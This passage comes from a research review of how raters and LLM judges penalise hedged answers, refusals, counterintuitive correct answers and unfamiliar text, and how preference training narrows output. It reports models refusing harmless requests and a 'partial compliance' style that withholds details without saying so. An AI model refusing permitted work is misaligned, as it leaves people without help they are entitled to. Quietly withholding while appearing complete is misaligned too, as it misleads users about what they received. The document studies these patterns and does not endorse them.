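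Human judges did better on the question-answering task. Nine people, working in groups of three, each assessed 100 answers against a reference answer. They were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. Raters with a reference answer can apparently ignore hedges, but ordinary raters seldom have one.

A follow-up study that included languages other than English suggests that awkward wording can create much of the apparent bias. For *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote 320 factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. They gave each version a correct and an incorrect answer, and wrote each answer in an assertive and a hedged form, for a total of 5,120 items. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and was always given a reference answer.

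In a pilot with 80 items, the judge accepted 95% of correct assertive answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. The researchers then found that some of the Hindi hedges were unnatural or ambiguous. After they rewrote the templates and expanded the test, the judge accepted 99.8% of correct assertive answers and 99.9% of correct hedged ones.

The results were different when the judge compared two answers. When both were correct, it preferred the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases and called the other four ties. It was willing to call ties, and did so in 1,134 of 1,280 cases when both answers were wrong. But it preferred an assertive wrong answer to a hedged correct one in only 2 of 1,280 comparisons.

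A developer who used this judge to produce preference data would therefore get nearly perfect labels on which answer is true. But the data would also consistently penalize hedging, because the judge would reject the hedged answer whenever two correct answers differed only in tone. The effect may be specific to this judge and to short factual answers that closely match a reference. EMBER's larger judges were less affected than its smaller ones, and all the judges in both studies are at least two model generations old.

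A tentatively worded answer can score low for reasons other than bias against its wording. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave the lowest possible score to a job applicant who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The researchers suspect that "I try to" sounded unconfident, but the answer also lacked detail, which was the model's stated reason for the score.

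### Hedges that deserve to lose

If a model can reliably name the capital of France but answers that it might be Paris, the hedge is a fault because it misstates how reliable the answer is and makes the user check it needlessly. On this view, raters are right to mark down *empty* hedges, which the model adds out of habit or to answers it has good grounds for. Only a *warranted* hedge, one that matches the real chance of error, can be marked down wrongly.

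Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is always right on 80 of them and has an even chance of being right on the other 20. If it hedges on every answer, the user learns only that about one in ten is wrong, not which ones. If it hedges only on the uncertain 20, even in the same words, the user can check those and trust the rest.

About ten of the 20 uncertain answers will be correct, and the hedges on those ten are still warranted. An answer key shows only whether each answer is right, so it isn't enough to identify an empty hedge. That requires knowing how often the model is right on questions of the same kind, which a rater can't see from a single reply.

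Hedging on correct answers can also lead people to worse decisions. In another version of Zhou and colleagues' trivia game, Marvin hedged on five correct answers during the first 20 rounds. Players made the right decision in only 66% of those rounds, compared with 76% for players who saw five confident errors instead. But the players who saw needless hedges recovered fully afterwards, reaching 98%, while those misled by false confidence never fully recovered.

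Language models also seem prone to empty hedging. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes markers of genuine uncertainty from "performed" hesitancy. It found about twice as much performed hesitancy in model-written text as in text by human experts or non-experts. If much of the hedging raters see is performed, some of the penalty for hedging in preference data is deserved.

Most of the evidence so far can't settle how much raters penalise warranted hedges. The preference datasets don't record whether a hedge was warranted. The reward model test contained no answers, and Hosking and colleagues created caution by telling models to act as if they were ignorant. EMBER and its follow-up controlled for whether the answer was correct, so they can show that a judge was wrong to reject it. But they added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, so the hedges were unrelated to the chance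 of error. The hedges were also unrelated to the chance of error in two user studies that *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises. In one, by Xu and colleagues (2025), players of a word game were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice that included hedges or claims of certainty, the same pattern as in the preference data.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closer to a proper control. In one condition, an AI partner hedged only on the turns where it was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns barely changed, from 79% to 74%. In another condition, the system hedged according to its own estimate of its uncertainty, and 69% of the turns it flagged were wrong. Acceptance of the correct turns it flagged fell from 87% to 49%. The differences between this condition and the one without hedges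 were not statistically significant, but the drop illustrates how even warranted hedges can lead people to reject correct turns. When seven in ten flagged turns are wrong, it is sensible to doubt all of them, including those that are correct.

People in that experiment decided whether to accept what the system told them, whereas a rater decides which reply is better. Someone who rejects a hedged answer may still appreciate the warning. None of these experiments asked people to choose between two replies that differed only in that one had a warranted hedge. The preference data are therefore good evidence that hedges in general lose slightly more often than they win, but weak evidence that this is true of warranted hedges.

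Clearer instructions could help raters draw the distinction. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for producing preference data, uses a prompt that has annotators judge whether an answer's confidence "aligns with response correctness". The prompt groups answers that are correct and confident with answers that say precisely where they may be wrong, and treats vague doubt about a subtle mistake separately. Developers can also reward calibrated confidence without relying on raters to notice it.

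### Doubt that people accept

Experiments on human advice suggest that people object to some expressions of doubt much more than to others. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), by the psychologists Gaertig and Simmons, reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about uncertain events. Participants judged confident advisers more favourably than advisers who said they were "not sure". But they did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one who gave uncertain advice. However, people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

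Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, went on to test whether people act on such advice. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made predictions, mostly about sports results, with money at stake. They then saw a forecast, which in ten of the studies came from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, for example that two American football teams would score 45 points between them. Others also read that the total had a 75% chance of falling between 30 and 60. In all but one study, participants who saw the interval were more inclined to follow the forecast, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

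These intervals came from past data, betting odds and published forecasts, so the doubt was broadly warranted. They were also informative, because "between 30 and 60" describes the game, while "I'm not sure" mainly describes the adviser. One of the user studies in *Why Bother Me Again?*, by Kim and colleagues (2024), found a similar contrast with AI-generated search answers. First-person hedges made people less confident in the answer and less willing to act on it, while impersonal hedges had no significant effect. The first-person hedges also made people's own answers more accurate.

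Raters might not be as forgiving of a chatbot's doubt about an established fact. Everybody knows that a football score is uncertain before the game, so an honest forecaster has to give a range. But the capital of Mauritania is a settled fact that the user could look up, and a model that hedges about it shows a gap in its knowledge. The advice studies show that people can welcome doubt when the outcome itself is uncertain, but they don't test how people react to a gap of that kind.

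Expressions of uncertainty don't always help people, even when people accept them. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty to people using the model to make decisions. Marking uncertainty on individual words or word fragments made users agree with the model more. Showing it for the relations between parts of an answer made them less confident in their own answers and less likely to search the internet or open the links provided. The users treated the uncertainty display as a substitute for checking.

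## Refusals of harmful requests

Unlike a hedged answer, which the user can still use, a refusal withholds the answer altogether. If someone asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to an ex-partner, the chatbot should decline. But on a public voting site, the person who asked also votes on the reply, and may mark down the refusal because they wanted the letter.

Models also decline harmless requests, and users are right to mark those refusals down. A low score for a refusal is therefore evidence of a rating error only if the refusal was appropriate.

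### Votes on refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch left out conversations with more than one user message, partly because users in them may have been trying to get round an earlier refusal.

To identify refusals, Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on the labels. The labels record why a reply holds back and how far. An *ethical* reply holds back because of harm, law or propriety, and a *technical* one because the model lacks an ability or information, such as today's gold price. If a reply gave both kinds of reason, Pasch counted it as ethical. A *refusal* doesn't attempt the task. A *disclaimer* states a reservation but still helps, like a reply that discourages gambling and then gives the betting formula. The classifier matched the hand labels on 88% of the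 replies set aside for testing.

| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Normal answers won only 36% of the time because many votes had no winner. With 31% of votes tied, answers that won as often as they lost would win 34.5% of the time. Arena also lets voters say that both replies are bad, and the study presumably counts these votes as ties, since it has no separate category for them.

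Ethical refusals won 8% of the time overall and 4% against normal answers. Leaving out ties, they lost more than six times as often as they won. Under the reward formula, their reward is about 1.85 lower than their opponents'. The earlier estimates of this gap were 0.32 for corrections that users need and 0.18 for hedges.

Voters were much more tolerant of ethical disclaimers than of refusals. Replies with disclaimers won 27% of the time against normal answers, so a reply that expresses ethical concern can still win if it also gives the user some help.

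Pasch suggests that ethical refusals did worse than technical ones because they seem to pass judgment on the user. That may be true, but the two kinds of refusal respond to different requests. The competing answer may be an invented figure when a model declines to give today's gold price, or a good insult when it declines to write one. We can't use the votes to separate the effect of the refusal's tone from the appeal of the alternative.

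### Sensitive requests and longer refusals

Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter for content such as hate, violence and instructions for crime. It flagged 796 of the 2,655 prompts. Ethical refusals of flagged prompts won 11% and lost 43%, while refusals of unflagged prompts won 7% and lost 55%. The reward penalty was about 1.36 for flagged prompts and 2.06 for unflagged ones.

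Pasch takes this as a sign that users accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly inappropriate. However, these figures don't adjust for how the other model responded. Both models are more likely to refuse when a prompt is flagged, and a refusal does better against another refusal than against a normal answer. This may account for some of the apparent tolerance.

The study's breakdown of results by type of content looks unreliable. It lists identical win, loss and tie rates for 42 sexual prompts and 234 violent ones, and two categories of illicit prompts also have the same rates as each other.

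Among ethical refusals, the win rate also rose with length, by 9 points per standard deviation (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 15 points). It rose only 1.6 points with a similar increase in how closely the refusal's wording matched the prompt's subject. Longer refusals often include reasons or suggest alternatives, so the length result doesn't show whether voters valued the explanation, the extra help or just the apparent effort.

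### How many of the losing refusals were appropriate?

The moderation filter provides a rough first estimate of how many losing refusals were appropriate. Multiplying the number of refusals in each group by its loss rate gives about 340 losing refusals of flagged prompts and 1,020 of unflagged ones. If the filter perfectly identified the requests a model should decline, a quarter of the losing refusals would have been appropriate.

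The filter wasn't designed to judge whether a refusal was appropriate. It can flag violent fiction that a model could safely write, and it can miss a harmful request in innocent wording. If 20% of the flagged requests were harmless and 5% of the unflagged ones were harmful, 24% of the losing refusals would have been appropriate. If 40% of the unflagged requests were harmful instead, the share would be 50%. Pasch says that the unflagged prompts often involved low-stakes matters such as light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games, which suggests a share closer to the lower figure, but nobody reviewed those prompts to judge whether each refusal was warranted.

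Counting the wrong votes would require knowing what the winning replies said, as well as which refusals were appropriate. A winning reply may have declined more helpfully or offered safe information on the same subject, and a rater would be right to prefer it to a curt refusal. The vote is wrong only if the winning reply gave help that it should have withheld, or was worse in some other way.

The data therefore don't allow a good estimate of the share of errors. The best evidence of errors is that refusals lost about four times as often as they won even on flagged prompts, most of which probably called for some restraint. Movva and colleagues also found a preference against refusals in Arena votes, using feature analysis, and then relabeled harmful examples.

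Any better estimate would need an agreed standard for what a model should decline. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. A vote against such a refusal is an error if the standard requires models to support even absurd rules, but not otherwise.

### What refusals cost a developer

Developers have a commercial reason to care about these votes whether or not the voters are right. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate a discrete choice model, which uses people's choices to estimate how much they value different features of the options. Their model covers whether a user sends a safe or a risky prompt, and which language model's reply the user prefers, given that either may refuse.

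Researchers found that proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares than open-source ones, but also refused more. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky prompts. If a regulator required every model to follow the same moderation policy, the market could become more concentrated, because proprietary models would no longer lose those users to more permissive rivals. A company that moderates more strictly than its rivals therefore loses some users even when its answers are otherwise better.

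Estimating market share from votes on a free website requires assumptions. In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, Caoui (2025) explains one approach, although the study is about answer quality and style rather than refusals. It estimates the value of individual replies from Arena votes, then averages over the mix of prompts that people send to ChatGPT. It considers two extremes, in which users either pick the best model for each prompt or use one company's models for everything. If a model refused some risky prompts, the first kind of user would take only those prompts elsewhere. The second would weigh the occasional refusals against the quality of every other answer, and might either tolerate them or leave altogether.

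Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used logs of real conversations with 15 models to measure whether users sent another message after a refusal. Model outputs are partly random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev used this variation as a natural experiment because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever reply they get, which would make a simple comparison misleading.

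The adjustment made a large difference for some models. In the raw data, users of Koala-13B, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal. After the adjustment, the gap was about 3 points and not statistically significant. Of the 13 combinations of model and user group with precise enough estimates, seven showed a significant drop, ranging from 3 to 17 points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4, from March 2023. The November 2023 and January 2024 versions had drops of 13 and 10 points.

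These numbers measure the commercial cost of refusals, not their quality. If a person gives up after a model declines to help with a crime, the refusal has worked. Continuing the conversation isn't a sign of satisfaction either. Among GPT-3.5 Turbo users with risky prompts, 78% of the messages written after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

### Paid annotators and LLM judges

Paid annotators may not want what the user wanted, and they can follow a written policy. How they rate refusals depends heavily on that policy. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first, which could lead them to side with the user. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for harmlessness, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful of two. The researchers then treated the other reply as better. Refusals should do well under that rule, including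 some that withhold harmless information.

The most direct test would be to have Arena voters and annotators with a safety policy judge the same replies. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, made a similar comparison by asking two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, to choose between replies that users had already compared.

| Result | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
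| Ethical refusals won | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusals lost | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Ethical refusals tied | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Technical refusals won | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Technical refusals lost | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Technical refusals tied | 39% | 14% | 9% |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, but this overstates the difference in how much they preferred refusals. GPT-4o rejected ethical refusals about as often as users did, and Llama rejected them more often. Both models declared far fewer ties than users did, which also raised the win rate of technical refusals. When both replies are refusals, picking one instead of declaring a tie adds a win for refusals without showing a preference for refusing.

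Pasch also ran a regression that adjusts for length, similarity to the prompt and the type of reply the other model gave. An ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o. A technical refusal reduced it by 20 points with users, 29 with Llama and 20 with GPT-4o. Llama and GPT-4o were more lenient than users towards ethical refusals but not technical ones, and they still preferred other replies to ethical refusals on average.

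Pasch suspects that safety training led the judges to favour such refusals, but can't test this in the study and doesn't say whether the users or the judges were right. A developer who replaces users with an LLM judge may get fewer votes against appropriate refusals, but may also reward more refusals that are excessive. Whether this reduces the total number of errors depends on how many of the refusals were appropriate, which the Arena data don't show.

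### The decision and its delivery

Users might object to the decision to refuse or just to how the model expresses it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested this with 480 participants, who each rated eight replies. Before seeing a reply, participants read a question and were asked to imagine having a particular motive for asking it. For example, the motive for asking how to start a fire without matches was either to prepare for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime.

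The researchers compared a full answer with four alternatives. A direct refusal contained only the refusal, and an explained refusal added a reason. A redirection combined a refusal with related information. *Partial compliance* gave general information without actionable details, and without mentioning that anything was left out. The table shows how far each alternative scored below a full answer on seven-point scales.

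| Type of reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 |

Adding an explanation removed only about a fifth of the loss in satisfaction caused by a direct refusal. An explained refusal still doesn't provide the requested information, so most of the objection seems to be to the decision to refuse. Kireyev found something similar in real conversations with a version of GPT-4, where short refusals reduced the chance of another message by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6.

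Partial compliance removed more than half of the loss. It gives the user some information and hides the fact that the model has withheld the rest. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, even though the explained refusal openly stated what the model was doing. Some of partial compliance's advantage may therefore come from users not noticing the refusal, much as readers can miss a correction buried in a long reply. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving people the same general information with and without a sentence saying that the model has left something out.

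The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings. It explained 0.04% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found a reply, while the type of reply explained about 22%. The experiment is better evidence about the wording of refusals than about whether people with bad intentions mark down refusals they know are right. Participants were playing a role, and the questions were mild. They included requests for classic jokes, the benefits of a balanced diet and an explanation of how vaccines work. The motive was not in the question, so a real chatbot would have no reason to decline most of them.

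Zheng and colleagues also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of reply. These models often ranked partial compliance last, and when the prompt included a malicious motive, several ranked direct refusal first. But two of the reward models scored full answers to harmful-looking questions highest, whatever the motive. A language model could therefore learn different habits depending on which reward model its developers chose, and many of those habits would not match what users said they preferred.

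Refusals have changed since the Arena votes. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and examined how they declined. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason and 23% gave no reason. In 39%, the model actually gave some safer help, such as information or resources, rather than just offering it. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in only 0 to 4%.

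The added safer help should make refusals more acceptable to users if Zheng and colleagues' results carry over, but the ethical reasons could make them less acceptable when they sound like criticism. About 40% of refusals of prompts about suicide and self-harm described the request or the user's intention as wrong. Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with clinical guidance to avoid judgment. A rater may agree that the model should have refused and still be right to mark down such a reply for how it refused.

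## Answers that are counterintuitive or unfamiliar

People may reject the correct answer to a probability puzzle even though, unlike a judgment about when a model should refuse, it doesn't depend on anyone's standards.

In September 1990, the columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a reader's puzzle in *Parade* magazine. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors. One has a car behind it and the other two have goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to reveal a goat, then lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. Vos Savant wrote that the contestant should switch. The puzzle became known as the Monty Hall problem, after the host of *Let's Make a Deal*.

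### Why switching wins

Suppose the car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the host must open an unchosen door that hides a goat and then offer the switch. If the contestant picks door 1, there are three equally likely cases.

| Car is behind | Host opens | Staying with door 1 | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | Door 2 or 3 | Wins | Loses |
| Door 2 | Door 3 | Loses | Wins |
| Door 3 | Door 2 | Loses | Wins |

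Switching wins in two of the three cases, and the same count works for a contestant who starts with door 2 or door 3.

The usual objection is that two closed doors remain, so each must have a 50% chance. This overlooks how the host chose which door to open. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a general formula. When the contestant has picked door 1, the host has revealed a goat behind door 3 and the car was equally likely to be anywhere, it reduces to

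chance that switching wins = h₂ / (h₁ + h₂)

Here h₁ is the chance that the host opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, and h₂ is the same chance when the car is behind door 2. Under the standard rules h₁ is 1/2 and h₂ is 1, so switching wins 2/3 of the time. If the host opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to reveal a goat, both would be 1/2, and the objectors would be right. If he offered a switch only to contestants who had first picked the car, h₂ would be 0 and switching would always lose.

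### The readers who disagreed

In *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, a *New York Times* article, Tierney (1991) reported vos Savant's estimate that she had received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing with her. Close to 1,000 critics signed their letters with a PhD. Robert Sachs, a mathematics professor, urged her to confess her error and later apologised for his own. She defended the answer in several more columns, but the criticism continued.

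Vos Savant's original column didn't say that the host must always open a door and offer a switch, so strictly speaking, the published question had no single answer. When Tierney visited Monty Hall at home, Hall noticed this omission and used it to beat him repeatedly. But vos Savant said that her critics never raised this objection, and those whom Tierney quotes insisted that the answer was 50%.

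Letters can't show how common the mistake is, because readers who agreed had less reason to write. Laboratory studies give a better estimate. In an experiment by Granberg and Brown (1995), 87% of 228 participants stuck with their first door. *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma* (Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues, 2018) reports rates between 79% and 87% across cultures. Practice helps, but many people still stick after many rounds with feedback.

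Sticking with a door isn't the same as rejecting vos Savant's answer. Someone who thinks the odds are equal sees no harm in staying. But Saenen and colleagues also found that most people think the odds are equal, and a rater who believes this would mark the correct answer wrong.

### What a reward model would learn from such readers

Suppose raters compare two replies to the Monty Hall puzzle. One recommends switching because it wins two times in three, and the other says that switching makes no difference. If 87% of raters choose the second reply, the correct one gets a reward about 1.90 lower, close to the penalty of 1.85 for ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena. A majority vote of five such raters would pick the wrong reply about 98% of the time.

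The 87% figure measures what people did when they faced the puzzle without help, so it is only indirect evidence of how raters would judge a correct answer. Raters who saw a table of cases next to that answer might do better.

If raters did the same on many questions, the reward model could learn to favour whichever answer seems obvious. This rule would often work, because obvious answers are often right. It would fail on questions where intuition misleads people, which are also those where a correct answer could teach them the most.

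### Other questions that mislead people

Few experiments have tested directly how raters judge correct but counterintuitive model answers. Sharma and colleagues came closest with their test of 266 misconceptions, in which crowdworkers chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. In the studies below, people answered questions or judged statements themselves, so the results suggest how often a rater would start with the wrong belief, but not how the rater would judge a good answer after reading it.

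The bat-and-ball problem is a well-known example. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. In *Upon Repeated Reflection*, 43.5% of workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk gave the correct answer and 53.2% said 10 cents. If each of these workers compared the two answers and preferred their own, the correct one would win 45% of comparisons. It might well win more, because a rater who sees "5 cents" can check it with one addition. The Monty Hall answer is harder to check, and repeated explanations failed to convince many readers.

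Asking raters how sure they are would not reliably expose these mistakes. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* reports four studies using puzzles of this kind. In the first two, people who got the puzzles wrong were as confident as people who answered general-knowledge questions correctly. People who solved the puzzles were even more confident, so confidence was somewhat informative. But a developer who discards only weak preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, would probably keep many of these errors.

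Judging whether a statement is true is closer to a rater's task than solving a puzzle is. In *Inhibitory control and counterintuitive science and maths reasoning in adolescence*, young people judged ordinary statements correctly 82.2% of the time and statements designed around common misconceptions 54.7% of the time. Accuracy varied from one statement to another, so the near-chance second figure does not show that they were guessing. If most participants misjudged a statement, counting their votes would not be enough to recover the correct answer.

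Expertise may not help raters much either. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026), an economist, a statistician and a medical specialist predicted the direction of 40 policy outcomes. The economist got 26 right and the other two got 25 each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right on 43.2% of a set of counterintuitive cases, while the newer GPT-5.2 remained highly accurate on them. Three people are too few to say much about experts, but the comparison shows how a model could become more accurate than the people rating it.

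Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave 50 people 27 ordinary multiple-choice questions and three trick questions with no correct option. On average, participants answered 26.5 of the ordinary questions correctly and spotted 2.02 of the trick questions. The paper's conclusion that over 80% of participants struggled with the trick questions is hard to reconcile with these averages. The paper also reports that 14 people spotted none of the trick questions. If so, at least 29 of the other 36 must have spotted all three for the average to reach 2.02. The failures were therefore concentrated in a minority of participants, and a majority vote would probably have corrected them.

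Góral and colleagues also had annotators check 50 preferred answers from a filtered part of HH-RLHF, and found that more than 40% were wrong. This is worrying for the quality of the data, but the figure doesn't measure how often raters made mistakes, because the rejected answers may have been wrong too.

A direct test would be to show raters a counterintuitive correct answer and an intuitive wrong one, both well explained, and compare their choices with an answer key. The test could also vary how easy the correct answer is to check, to see whether raters' mistakes are like those on the bat-and-ball problem, which can be caught with one addition, or like those on the Monty Hall problem, which are harder to catch.

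### Typicality bias

Researchers have better measurements of a related preference, for familiar text over equally correct but less familiar text. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *typicality bias* and bases the idea on psychological research in which people liked things more after repeated exposure and judged easily processed text to be truer and better.

If a rater picks the more familiar of two equally good jokes about coffee, the vote isn't a false-negative rating error, because the losing joke is no more correct than the winner. But many such votes together can teach a model to tell the same few jokes, a harmful narrowing that researchers call *mode collapse*.

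Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log π(answer) + noise

Here π(answer) is the probability that a *base model* assigns to the answer given the prompt. A base model has had only the initial training on a large body of text, so it assigns familiar text a high probability. The weight α measures how much raters care about familiarity. If α is positive, the more familiar of two equally good answers gets the higher reward.

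To estimate the weight α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, then computed how probable each answer was, per word or word fragment, under two base models. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

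Suppose two answers differ by 0.4 in average log-probability, meaning that each word of the more familiar one is typically about 1.5 times as probable. With a weight of 0.57, the familiar answer's reward is 0.23 higher, and it wins about 56% of comparisons. This modest advantage is similar in size to the one plain statements have over hedged ones.

The test provides good evidence that raters favour predictable text when they consider two answers equally correct, but weaker evidence that familiarity itself is the cause. Helpfulness covers more than correctness, and predictable text may also be clearer or better organised, so part of the measured weight may reflect real quality. The correctness scores also came from raters, not an answer key, so some of the matched pairs may not have been equally correct.

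### How a positive weight narrows the output

Preference training maximises the average reward minus β times the distance from the starting model. If training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer is proportional to

π(answer) × e^(reward/β)

Adding α × log π(answer) to the reward multiplies this by π(answer) raised to the power α/β. Ignoring the noise, the new probability is proportional to

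π(answer)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so it doesn't affect their relative chances. Those depend only on the original probabilities raised to a power greater than 1, which increases large probabilities at the expense of small ones.

Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 78%, 20% and 2%. If α is four times β, they become 97%, 3% and 0.01%. The model can still produce all three jokes, but a user would almost always get the first.

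The estimated weights can't be put directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per word fragment, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Their estimates can still show how training amplifies a small preference, even with a perfectly accurate reward model. With an illustrative β of 0.1, the reward lead of 0.23 means that training multiplies the ratio of the more familiar answer's probability to the other answer's by about ten.

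In this model, an unfamiliar answer can also lose to a worse one if the penalty for unfamiliarity outweighs its advantage in quality. The HelpSteer pairs can't test this, because the researchers matched them on correctness. Counterintuitive answers can be familiar, too. After decades of articles about the Monty Hall problem, a base model may assign "switch" a higher probability than the answer most people would give. Measuring typicality bias therefore doesn't show how raters treat answers that contradict their intuition.

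### Recovering variety with a different prompt

Zhang and colleagues found that changing the prompt can recover much of the lost variety without retraining. In their method, *verbalized sampling*, the user might ask for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, for example, instead of one joke. Their explanation is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, which is a stock joke when the user asks for one, but a spread of jokes similar to what the model learned in its initial training when the user asks for a set with probabilities.

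Stories that begin "Without a goodbye" show the difference. In the three published examples from the ordinary prompt, a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out and a third about a DJ who collapses during a dance.

Thirty people per task also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar.

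| Task | One answer per request | Several answers per request | Several answers with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from requesting several at once. Requesting probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

Variety is also useful outside creative writing. In one experiment, models wrote 1,000 maths questions, which were then used to train smaller models. Questions from ordinary prompts lowered the smaller models' average accuracy on three maths tests from 32.8% to 30.6%. Questions from the best version of verbalized sampling raised it to 37.5%.

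### Suppressed or erased?

Training has not erased variety that a new prompt can bring back. Zhang and colleagues measured how much came back in poems written by Tulu 3, a family of models with public copies from each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4% for variety. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after training on example answers and to 10.8% after preference training, which is 23.8% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, the preference-trained model kept about 66.8% of the base model's variety.

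Most of the lost variety was therefore suppressed. The remaining third may have been erased, or this prompt may not have recovered it. A variety score also can't show that the recovered poems resemble those the base model would have written. The evidence for such a resemblance is better in a simpler task, naming a US state. Ordinary prompts kept producing California and Texas, while the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet gave under verbalized sampling closely matched how often each state appears in a large body of training text.

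The Tulu scores also show that preference data can't be the only cause of the drop in variety. Variety fell by more than half when the model trained on example answers, then by nearly half again during the preference training that followed.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, report less encouraging results for prompting. They compared base models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters with the publicly released assistant versions of those models. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. Asking for several different stories at once helped but did not close the gap. The researchers didn't ask for probabilities in this comparison, so the result isn't a direct test of verbalized sampling. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more from their method, which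 is compatible with larger models having lost more variety.

Springer and colleagues also changed the training by attaching notes on topic and other content to the texts in the initial training, so that the model learned to produce a wide range of notes. When they later trained it on example answers, they changed how it wrote an answer to fit its notes but not how it chose the notes. On the story test, a model with 2.5 billion parameters recovered roughly 85% of the variety that standard training had removed.

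### Whether narrowing is inevitable

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) shows that training on example answers doesn't have to narrow a model. Skobelev and colleagues measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, then divided the model's rate by the rate in human data. A ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied. On three large surveys, three of four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough training on real survey responses, all four came close to 1. On programming tasks, some models started too varied, and training also moved them towards the human level.

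This seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues, who found that more example answers made a model's answers less varied. The results probably differ because a model's answers reflect the variety of the examples it is trained on. Survey responses from thousands of people are diverse, but the example answers that developers use to train assistants often aren't.

More data would not solve the problem in preference training, because the exponent 1 + α/β stays above 1 however many votes the developer collects. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that this cause persists as preference data grows. They show that developers can avoid narrowing a model's answers by training on suitably varied examples, but not that more votes would make the answers more varied.

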